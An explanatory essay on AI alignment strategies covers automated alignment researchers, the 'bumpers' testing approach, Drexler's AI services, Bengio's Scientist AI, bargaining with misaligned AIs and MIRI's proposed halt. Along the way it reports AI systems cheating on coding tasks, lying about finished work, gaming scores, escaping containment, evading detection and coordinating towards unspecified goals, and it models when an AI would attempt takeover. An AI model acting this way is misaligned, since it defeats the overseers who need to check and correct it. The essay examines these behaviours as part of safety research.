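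The capabilities loop has at least begun. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 working days of AI agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. In June 2026, agents were still doing less than people. These are the company's own figures, and they measure effort rather than progress.

Carlsmith's practical worries are that AIs will learn to do capabilities research long before they can do alignment research, that companies will spend too little on safety, and that time will run out. The plan also needs a period when AIs are useful but can't yet overpower humanity, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

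### Handing over a little at a time

Developers already use AI models to grade other models' answers, monitor their reasoning and sort through transcripts of experiments. A fully automated researcher would also come up with ideas, criticise them, choose experiments and interpret the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer might move from today's uses to a fully automated researcher. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, and Irving is a co-author.

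In one sketch of how this could work, one generation of AI agents works with human researchers on aligning the next. They produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not secretly pursuing aims of its own. If that probability is high enough, the new agents join the research and help to assess their own successors. At first, people choose the research directions and interpret the evidence. Later, the agents propose new lines of research and new measures of success and write more of the assessments, while people act more like a funding body reviewing the work it has funded.

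Developers hope that if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, each new alignment problem will be small enough for the existing agents to solve. Carlsmith adds that people don't have to withdraw once the AIs are good enough. He uses "hand-off" only for the point when humans no longer contribute anything meaningful to the safety or quality of the research. Before then, the AIs could work at full speed while people watched and stepped in when they saw a problem.

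The weakness of a gradual handover is that it requires many sound judgements in a row. If each assessment has an independent probability $p$ of being sound, the probability that all $n$ of them are sound is

$$P(\text{all sound}) = p^n.$$

With ten generations, this is about 60% if $p = 0.95$ and about 90% if $p = 0.99$. These numbers are invented. The formula's result is too low if later generations can find and repair earlier mistakes, and too high if one bad assessment lets in agents whose own assessments are worse.

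### Trusting the researcher before anyone can check it

People who want to rely on an AI's account of how to align its successor can either check the account themselves or trust the AI that wrote it. Where they can't check it, they need to know that the AI is competent and honest on questions of this kind. Establishing that is an alignment problem, and they wanted the AI because they couldn't solve alignment problems well enough without it.

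Leahy and colleagues (2024), whom Carlsmith quotes, call this an "ordering error", because people have to achieve alignment before they can safely use AIs to achieve it. They complain that in such plans alignment "gets implicitly solved" at some point. Wentworth similarly charges that researchers leave the difficult work to a later AI.

The best reply is that the first automated researcher needs a much weaker guarantee than a superintelligence does. Soares's diamond argument is about keeping a very capable AI aimed at a chosen target. A superintelligence would have to behave well even when it could take over the world and nobody could follow its reasoning, and a single failure might be permanent. Human experts could at least partly judge the work of an AI at their own level. If it also lacked the means to overpower people, they could survive its failures and correct them.

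Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* turns this into a procedure. The name refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model with ordinary methods, then look for misalignment with many fairly independent tests. If they find any, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Once a model passes, they release it and keep monitoring. The approach is a bet that developers will reach a model with no warning signs after a reasonably small number of attempts, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. It gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety.

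How good that bet is depends on how often training goes wrong in the first place. Let $m$ be the share of training attempts that produce a misaligned model, and $q$ the chance that a misaligned model passes every test. If aligned models always pass and each attempt is independent, then

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{mq}{mq + (1 - m)}.$$

Suppose the tests miss 5% of misaligned models. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being misaligned. If 99% do, the chance is about 83%. Someone who expects alignment to fail almost every time can therefore reject the plan without doubting the tests. The essay acknowledges that the danger of repeated attempts depends partly on how often one expects alignment to fail. It also warns that repeated attempts select for models that the tests can't catch.

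*Putting up Bumpers* describes a limit to its own method. Once systems reason far better than people, existing training and tests may both stop working. The hope expressed in the essay is that automated researchers at human level will have found something better by then. The weaker guarantee therefore lets people avoid the circularity at the start, when trial and error can replace deep understanding, but it doesn't cover later generations of systems.

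The reply works only if people can build the first alignment MVP mostly by themselves. Carlsmith says that if building it took a great deal of AI help, that help would have to come from something other than an alignment MVP, or the plan would be circular. He is cautiously optimistic that developers mainly need much more of the experimental research they already do, which is also the kind he thinks AIs can safely automate first.

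### Research that people can test and research they can only argue about

Carlsmith's optimism depends on dividing research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The first improves a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. The second is empirical science, where researchers have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what it means, but further experiments can prove them wrong. The third is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, because they never get to observe the right answer.

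Some alignment work is easy to measure, such as counting how often a model flatters its users. Interpretability and studies of how training generalises are mostly empirical. Working out what agency is, describing how a future AI might fail, and judging whether the evidence shows that a system is safe to build are largely conceptual. Carlsmith thinks people have a strong record of judging empirical science and a weak one in philosophy, futurism and politics, where experts go on disagreeing. He counts even abstract work as empirical if it can be tested, so relativity qualifies because it made predictions.

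He would therefore automate empirical alignment research first and use it to prepare for the rest. Vast numbers of automated experiments could improve *scalable oversight*, the use of AIs to help people evaluate work they couldn't judge alone, for example by splitting it into smaller questions. He doesn't assume this will go far enough. A huge team of average crowd workers probably couldn't assess new research in string theory, he says, even if AIs debated it in front of them. Experiments could also show how an AI's behaviour carries over from work that people can check to work they can't, which would give people a reason to trust an AI researcher whose results they can't judge.

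An AI with aims of its own might sabotage safety research, and Carlsmith counts this among the most serious objections to the plan. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail catastrophically even without sabotage. They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success, and they worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Researchers can't safely give an advanced AI the chance to cause a disaster to see what it does, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty in a test. Judging how much the result reveals is a fuzzy task, even when the experiment itself has clear criteria for success.

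This weakens the division that Carlsmith relies on. An automated researcher could run a flawless experiment and still mislead people about safety, because drawing a conclusion from the experiment is conceptual work. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case always involves some conceptual work, but expects humans to be able to do it in the safety case for the first automated researchers.

Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI mistakes will be harder to find, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AIs may also make unexpected kinds of mistakes. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed such a task in 29% of samples. People can still catch most errors like these. In ordinary science, researchers can also wait for later work to expose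 the errors they miss, as physicists did with the luminiferous aether, the medium that light was supposed to travel through. In alignment, the correction might come only after somebody has released a dangerous system.

Even correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five miss it is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. If half of each test's failures come from a blind spot all five share, the chance is about 10%, more than 300 times as high. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share blind spots, and a large automated programme may produce too many results for anyone to trace the connections between them. Bowkis and colleagues see better oversight as one possible remedy, and training on easier tasks whose lessons carry over to harder ones as another. They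 consider both unsolved.

### AIs that have done alignment research

AI agents have already done some alignment research better than the people they were compared with, on problems that a computer could score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher represents humans, and the strong student represents an AI more capable than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

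$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's score if trained on correct answers} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, with 800 combined hours of work and at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum. They did best when people gave each of them a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without this, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still did almost three times as well as the humans.

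The best method also worked on mathematics (0.94), but less well on computer code (0.47). One of the agents' leading ideas produced no clear improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The agents also looked for ways to cheat. On the mathematics problems, for example, one ignored the teacher and told the student to choose whichever answer was most common. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

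Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the result does not make the models "general-purpose alignment scientists". It suggests that running many cheap experiments may make up for weak intuition about which ideas will work. People would then spend less time coming up with ideas and more time making sure that the tests measure the right thing, which Bowkis and colleagues consider the most dangerous part to get wrong.

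A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and power-seeking, in small open models. The agents read the literature, wrote up each method before testing it and had up to 48 hours. Anthropic reports that they closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

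Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people proposed one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

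The improvements may also have made the models worse in other ways. The study rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its samples were too small to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every winning method passed the check for damage.

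In one of the study's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve the alignment of an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a simulated audit, against 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is good evidence that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. It is weaker evidence that the stronger model became safe, because Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive heavy training on other tasks, the situation that worried Hubinger most.

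### How well AIs judge what to try

Some of the remaining alignment research will not come with a score, so progress depends heavily on how well AIs judge which experiments to run and what the results mean, an ability researchers call "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The models and humans being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI wrote and ran the code for all of them, so their own programming skill made little difference.

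Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. Everyone had 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its "compute multiplier" is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' multipliers have doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, about every 14.6 months.

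These tasks came with a clear measure of success, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the measure on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the models were still compared with humans who had the measure. Fable 5.1, another Claude model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck, while the strongest humans measured the random variation first and ignored gains smaller than that.

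The study shows that a model can outperform experts on these tasks by combining and adjusting known ideas. It classified 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a structural component missing from the existing literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result can't show that humans are more inventive. The AI company Prime Intellect saw something similar when agents tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, but no agent found a fundamentally new method.

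Jaffe and Sherburn also checked about 1,600 experiments from the models' best runs, including ones that failed, and found no inventions either. They warn that progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas. If alignment needs new ideas rather than better combinations of old ones, the fast-rising multipliers are a poor guide to how soon AIs could solve it.

AIs do worst on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use each. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. One paper asked how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and some of its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, so it is fairly close to alignment research. The agent's version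 of that paper scored 2 out of 6, and the agent's version of the other, about detecting when data has changed, scored 1.

The agents did all the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments and began with hypotheses much like the original authors'. But they rejected their best ideas after small, weak tests, and both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

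Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. But the AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, so the agents failed even with good criticism available. The agreement between reviewers is mildly encouraging for oversight, because AIs may be able to recognise poor research before they can do good research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, without a good paper for comparison, they can't tell whether the reviewers that rejected these papers would reject everything.

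The agents also handled disagreement between outside reviewing tools badly. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were far less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues found that both agents gave the lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An automated alignment researcher with this habit would be a poor judge of its own safety assessments.

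Choosing the research question may be even harder. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that repeatedly chose its own question, researched it and wrote a paper. AI reviewers rated the papers borderline or better for a workshop, but low on novelty. The study concludes that such agents most need to get better at formulating questions that matter.

Researchers could try to train that judgement into AIs, but they would need to agree on what good judgement is. Anthropic has built a test of taste in AI safety from 92 pairs of research proposals, each labelled with the one that experienced researchers prefer. Although the company looked for pairs on which people agree, it estimates that human researchers match the labels only 77% of the time.

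## The case for building AI that does not raise the problem

Even if automated alignment research succeeds, it still ends with people building a superintelligent agent and relying on it. Other researchers think people could have most of the benefits of advanced AI without building one. In their view, the danger comes from combining very broad abilities with long-term goals. The goals give a system a reason to seek power, and the abilities would let it succeed. If either is missing, most of the argument for loss of control no longer applies.

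Carlsmith thinks the benefits might come from systems that aren't agents, systems with very narrow abilities, or "myopic" systems, which pursue only immediate results. He also finds it plausible that large numbers of fast-running agents, each only somewhat smarter than a person, could supply much of what people want from superintelligence, and expects this to be notably safer.

### General ability without a general agent

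The most detailed design of this kind is in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which proposed replacing the single general agent with "comprehensive AI services". A service is a bounded task that a system does for someone, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. No system has to be able to do everything, because developing new services is itself a service. When a client needs something new, development systems interpret the request, ask questions, suggest designs, build and test a product, and monitor it in use. Together, the services could do whatever a general agent could, but no part would need goals for the world as a whole.

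Drexler's example of a safe superintelligent service is translation. A superhuman translator might know a great deal of psychology, history and chemistry, but its job ends when it has translated the text. If developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, it will spend its computation on translating, because anything else, including plotting, is waste. He therefore thinks that strong optimisation for a bounded task can make a system safer.

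Drexler also separates developing a system from using it. He describes stable systems that build other stable systems, with people testing each product before release, whereas in the older picture one agent improves itself and so has a stake in the changes it chooses. Developers can limit a component's size, the information it receives and what it remembers between jobs without understanding its internal workings.

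Soares warned that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler answers that cancer research consists of very different jobs, such as modelling cells, allocating budgets and treating patients, and he finds it hard to imagine developers training one system to do them all as a single task. In January 2026 he applied the same idea to large projects in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. In his proposal, rival AI models suggest plans and criticise each other's. People choose a plan with AI advice, specialised systems carry out the pieces with fixed budgets and limited authority, and other systems watch for problems. He points out that human institutions sent spacecraft to the Moon this way, though no single person understood everything involved.

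If this works, nobody has to find a goal that stays safe when a superintelligence pursues it without limit. Corrigibility also becomes easier, since people can discard any proposal and every plan includes a way to revise it. But developers still have to make each component do its job honestly and stop the collection from behaving like an agent with aims nobody chose. Drexler said in 2019 that this second problem needed further study. He also saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expected a full set of services to make dangerous agents easier to build.

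### Soares's dilemma about services

Soares doubts that intelligence can be divided up in this way. He argues that either the separate services lack what is central to intelligence and are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem. The obvious candidate is the service that develops other services. If it can only adjust known designs, it may not be enough to protect the world from more dangerous AI, but if it can do years of original research, it has to make long plans and get around obstacles.

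In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares explains why that ability worries him. A system that succeeds at long, difficult tasks must keep steering back towards its target when something blocks it, and he says it "wants" the target, meaning only that it behaves this way. One reader objected that people can plan the destruction of the world without wanting it. Another replied that this only shows that a planner needn't want the particular thing it is planning, whereas Soares was asking whether it could plan so well without wanting anything.

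A better objection is that a language model could be a good tool for long tasks without wanting anything, if somebody asked it for the next step each time an obstacle appeared. But the model and the repeated questions would together still pursue the target. Soares agrees that language models lack preferences that stay coherent over time, unless somebody builds a program around them that produces such preferences. Today's AI agents are models inside programs of roughly this kind, so the dilemma applies to the model and program together.

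Drexler can accept all this as long as the target is bounded. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he agrees that a system with unbounded, persistent goals would seek power, but says that high ability doesn't require such goals. A system that has to finish an assignment on time and within budget has reason to use fewer resources. He adds an argument from evolution, which is also the theme of *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025). Organisms that didn't preserve themselves left no descendants, whereas developers select AI models for how well they do tasks.

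The weak point in this reply is that a system may resist shutdown just to finish its job, even if it does not value survival for its own sake. The incidents of 2026 suggest that even bounded jobs can lead systems to reason this way. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September, Bengio describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Drexler lists such cheating among the remaining risks but regards it as a problem for engineering and governance. That may be right, but the engineers would still be working on a smaller version of the alignment problem.

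Evidence from the same year also weakens the other half of the dilemma. AI agents given a few days, a fixed budget and a score to improve have already outperformed experts at some alignment research, so bounded systems are clearly relevant. How much of the alignment problem a component contains seems to vary with how long and open-ended its job is, and Soares's argument is strongest for services that do original research over years.

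### An AI that predicts without acting

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that is extremely intelligent but has no goals. He and his colleagues proposed the design, called Scientist AI, in a paper in February 2025. That June he launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's *Research* divides agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the ways a system can affect the world. LawZero plans to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

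In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues attribute unwanted goals to two features of current training. Models learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and developers then reward the models for the effect their answers have on human judges. Scientist AI is supposed to be trained without either feature.

To avoid imitation, its developers would rewrite the training data so that most sentences become records of what someone said. "The bridge is safe" becomes "the city engineer said on this date that the bridge is safe". The system then has to explain why the engineer said so, and one possible explanation is that the bridge really is safe. In the simplest case, it would apply Bayes' rule:

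$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{claims})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{claims})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{claims} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{claims} \mid \text{false})}$$

Suppose a statement starts with a 20% chance of being true, and a website is three times as likely to make the statement if it is true as if it is false. If ten websites make the claim independently, the probability that it is true rises above 99.9%. If nine of them copied the first, the probability rises only to about 43%. A system that imitated its data would repeat the claim in both cases. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true.

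The other change is that training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. If developers rewarded a system for forecasts of bank failures that came true after publication, it could learn to announce failures that happen because the announcement starts a panic. LawZero would instead train its predictor on a fixed set of data, so it could still predict the panic but would get no credit for causing one. If two forecasts would each make themselves true, separate code would choose between them by written criteria, such as which has less predicted harm.

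Training on a fixed set of data could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability of this. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind a safety filter raises the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. They then sort all possible predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

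$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R.$$

The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the conclusion depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. The case for a small $R$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a filter for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful steps for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$.

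They offer the number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. One general bias, such as underrating slow psychological harm, could produce all 10,000 errors. They expect broad errors to move a predictor into a less accurate band. But $R$ is the largest share in any band, so a single band where such a bias is common would spoil the bound.

The case for a small $C$ is that training never rewards harm, so dangerous predictors can become common only if danger goes along with something training does reward, such as accuracy. Soares expects something close to this. In his essay on wanting, he says an AI good enough at answering hard and varied questions would probably also have goals, and its main goal probably wouldn't be answering questions. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.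 If $C$ were a billion, the theorem would rule nothing out. Very capable predictors are also extremely rare before training, yet training still produces them. So the rarity of dangerous predictors is reassuring only if Soares is wrong that ability and goals go together.

Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly, and that experiments could refute the claim that $R$ is small but couldn't confirm it on their own. The paper reports no experiments, and it specifies what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it. An argument based on training is still useful because tests of behaviour are becoming harder to trust. In an experiment described on LawZero's research page, language models could often tell which sentence they had been reading when researchers masked part of their internal activity or added noise to it. Developers sometimes use such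 masking in training, so a model might learn to recognise when it is being trained.

If the design works, it removes the main pressure towards hidden goals. It only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the predictor might have beliefs that it can't put into words. In a talk on the project, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claims that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

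People would also have to define the harms the filter should prevent. The paper concedes that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve alignment by itself. An imperfect definition may be enough, because only the filter uses it and the predictor does not optimise against it. Small risks could still add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of a harm by 1% and the effects compounded, a one-in-a-million chance would grow to about 2%. A filter that judged each answer separately might approve all of them.

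### Asking an AI what people would want

Some older accounts of alignment required a superintelligence to care about people's "extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Building that concern into a machine looks extremely hard. Carlsmith thinks an AI that answers questions honestly is probably enough, provided people can make other AIs' actions depend on its answers. They could ask it whether they would regret a plan on reflection, and block the plan if the answer was yes. He also doubts that people need to answer such deep questions to avoid flagrantly bad behaviour.

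This would remove the need to put human values into an AI's goals, but people would still have to make a very capable system honest and know that it is. Soares's argument about truthful AI suggests that this is most of the difficulty. Carlsmith distinguishes between verifying an output by examining it and by examining the process that produced it. Nobody could directly check an answer about what humanity would want after long reflection, so people would have to trust the process. Scientist AI would be one candidate, though LawZero promises only an honest estimate from the data and says there is no guarantee that it would find moral truth.

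People would also have to ask the right questions and do something safe when the AI couldn't answer. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. This is reasonable for a research assistant, but less so for a system that is treating a patient or defending a network. They say an agent would need a safe fallback action for such cases, and leave the safety of agents built around the predictor to later work.

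### Giving a misaligned AI a better option

Another proposal accepts that an AI may have long-range goals that people don't share, and tries to make cooperation its best choice. Carlsmith points out that whether an AI attempts a takeover depends on its other options as well as its motives. Suppose successful takeover is worth $T$ to the AI and has probability $p$ of working. People offer a deal worth $D$, and the AI thinks they will keep it with probability $q$. If a failed takeover and a broken deal are both worth nothing, the AI does better by cooperating when

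$$qD > pT.$$

Suppose takeover is worth 100 to the AI and the deal is worth 40. If takeover has a 30% chance of success, the AI will cooperate only if it is more than 75% confident that people will keep their word. If takeover has a 90% chance, even complete confidence isn't enough. So bargains look most useful with AIs that would probably fail to take over, and with AIs whose wants are modest enough for people to satisfy.

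The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose using law to make the promises believable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they compare the relationship between people and misaligned AIs to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. They would give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. A single large bargain would be hard to enforce, but many small trades could give each side a growing reason to stay at peace, because war would end the trade.

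This removes the need for an AI to share human goals, but leaves people with agents whose goals they didn't choose and who can now acquire property. If the AIs became much more capable, $p$ would rise and people would have less to offer. A deal that prevents takeover may also fail to produce good work. Carlsmith says the AI must also see doing the task as its best option apart from takeover. In research that people can't check, it could collect its payment for bad work. Bargaining therefore fits best as a backup while AIs are useful but still weak enough to need human cooperation.

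### Would anyone choose the safer design?

Services and predictors also face the commercial objection that agents earn more. An owner who just wants more money would gain a great deal from an agent told to earn it however it can, with hardly any supervision. A reader of Drexler's work pointed out that services can do an economy's productive work but don't give owners such an agent.

Drexler argued in 2019 that general agents "offer no compelling value", because customers pay for results and services could supply the same results. He expected competition to push people into giving AI direct control where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence or financial trading. He thought leaders would keep their authority over strategy, since an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. But he expected someone to build general agents unless others actively prevented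 it, because many people want to. He hoped highly capable services would come first and help with security.

Soares, by contrast, thinks that systems without such divisions will gain abilities rapidly and end the world before people can use separate services to save it.

By 2026 the leading products are agents. LawZero described the leading companies in 2025 as increasingly focused on generalist systems that could plan and act across almost all the tasks people do. Buyers and developers evidently want systems that need less supervision, and OpenAI had the same aim for the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

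Drexler doesn't accept that this refutes him. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he said his model fitted the new reality quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he expected. In 2026 he sees "agentic" products as ways of organising work on particular tasks, and he notes that developers increasingly combine many components. The summary of a June 2025 post on his blog, *AI Prospects*, is that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". Some readers find his recent work hard to assess, and one commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* complains of big metaphors that don't explain how anything works.

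Drexler has a point about how companies organise the work, since most agents do get an assignment, a budget and an end point. But the components are much less specialised than his plan needs. In Anthropic's automated research, for example, every member of a team ran the same general model. Drexler relies on diverse critics and monitors to prevent components from colluding, and copies of one model aren't diverse. Assignments are also becoming less limited. "Run this company" is a single task too, and it is the kind of long task that worried Hubinger most.

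LawZero's predictor could fit into this market without replacing other companies' agents, by checking them and blocking dangerous actions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but that claim is about predictions, and customers pay for agents that get things done. LawZero is now working on agents built around the predictor. The post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that success with Scientist AI would bring back the same alignment failures as agentic AI. This objection is more serious for LawZero's planned agents than for the predictor alone.

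A predictor used to guard an AI agent also has to be capable enough to assess the agent's plans. LawZero's rules forbid training the predictor by rewarding outcomes in the world, but other developers can use that kind of training to make their agents better at long tasks. If the predictor falls behind the agents, it will either miss dangerous plans or block so many harmless ones that companies have a reason to switch it off. Unless the law limits the kinds of AI that companies may build, the design has to be good enough for makers of agents to want it.

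## The case for halting development and making people smarter first

A law restricting which AIs companies may build could protect a safer design from competition. Some of the people most convinced that the core problem is real want governments to go much further and stop frontier AI development everywhere. Several of them want to use the time to make people smart enough to solve alignment themselves.

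### How MIRI went from research to campaigning

Soares's institute, MIRI, spent most of its history working directly on alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but within about three years he realised that somebody would have to align such a system. According to MIRI's own history, its researchers worked on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018 and also tried approaches that involved more engineering from 2017. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their own research, or anyone else's, would succeed in time.

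The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* said that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communications over research from then on. The *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* says the objective is to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's team on the mathematical foundations of agency left that year to continue its work independently. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares took MIRI's warning of extinction to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI now says that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until somebody solves alignment.

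Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien think events since the book came out support their case. Their post for its first anniversary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), describes agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July.

MIRI still held the same view of the alignment problem when it changed its strategy. If alignment is as hard as Soares argued in 2022, and the research can't be hurried, then time is the scarcest resource. But MIRI's lack of success is only modest evidence that alignment is that hard, since a small organisation working on one family of ideas could also have failed because those ideas were wrong.

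### What a halt would involve

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team, describes how governments could carry out a halt. The plan starts with the United States and China, because a country that stopped alone would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

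The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs above $10^{22}$. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Anyone with more computing power than 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

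Limiting computation isn't enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. If an AI takes $C_0$ operations to train now, then after $t$ years it takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^t}.$$

At that rate, an AI that needs $10^{24}$ operations today would need only $10^{22}$ in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without telling the coalition. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban the research as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

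Scher and colleagues recommend preparing for a halt that lasts decades. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows whether that would be enough. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed on which methods work. They reject a short pause followed by automated alignment research as an irresponsible gamble, because AIs strong enough to solve the problem quickly are also more likely to be dangerous.

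The plan has major drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues list many of them. People would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. Scher and colleagues also concede that nobody yet has the political will to agree to the plan.

The draft treaty has a technical weakness that may matter sooner. It mainly controls training, and Scher and colleagues say that governments must act before AIs can substantially automate AI research. After that, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which is far more intrusive. OpenAI's agents already work more hours than its human researchers, so a treaty signed now might need those controls from the start.

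The draft also leaves open who would build the successful research field it requires. If the problem is too hard for the people now working on it, extra decades may not be enough.

### One person in a trillion

Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI and concluded that he wasn't smart enough to solve the alignment problem, and he doesn't think anyone alive is, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026). In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024), he argues that coping with advanced AI will probably require answers to philosophical problems that people alive today can't solve in the few decades available. He wants to create many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above the mean.

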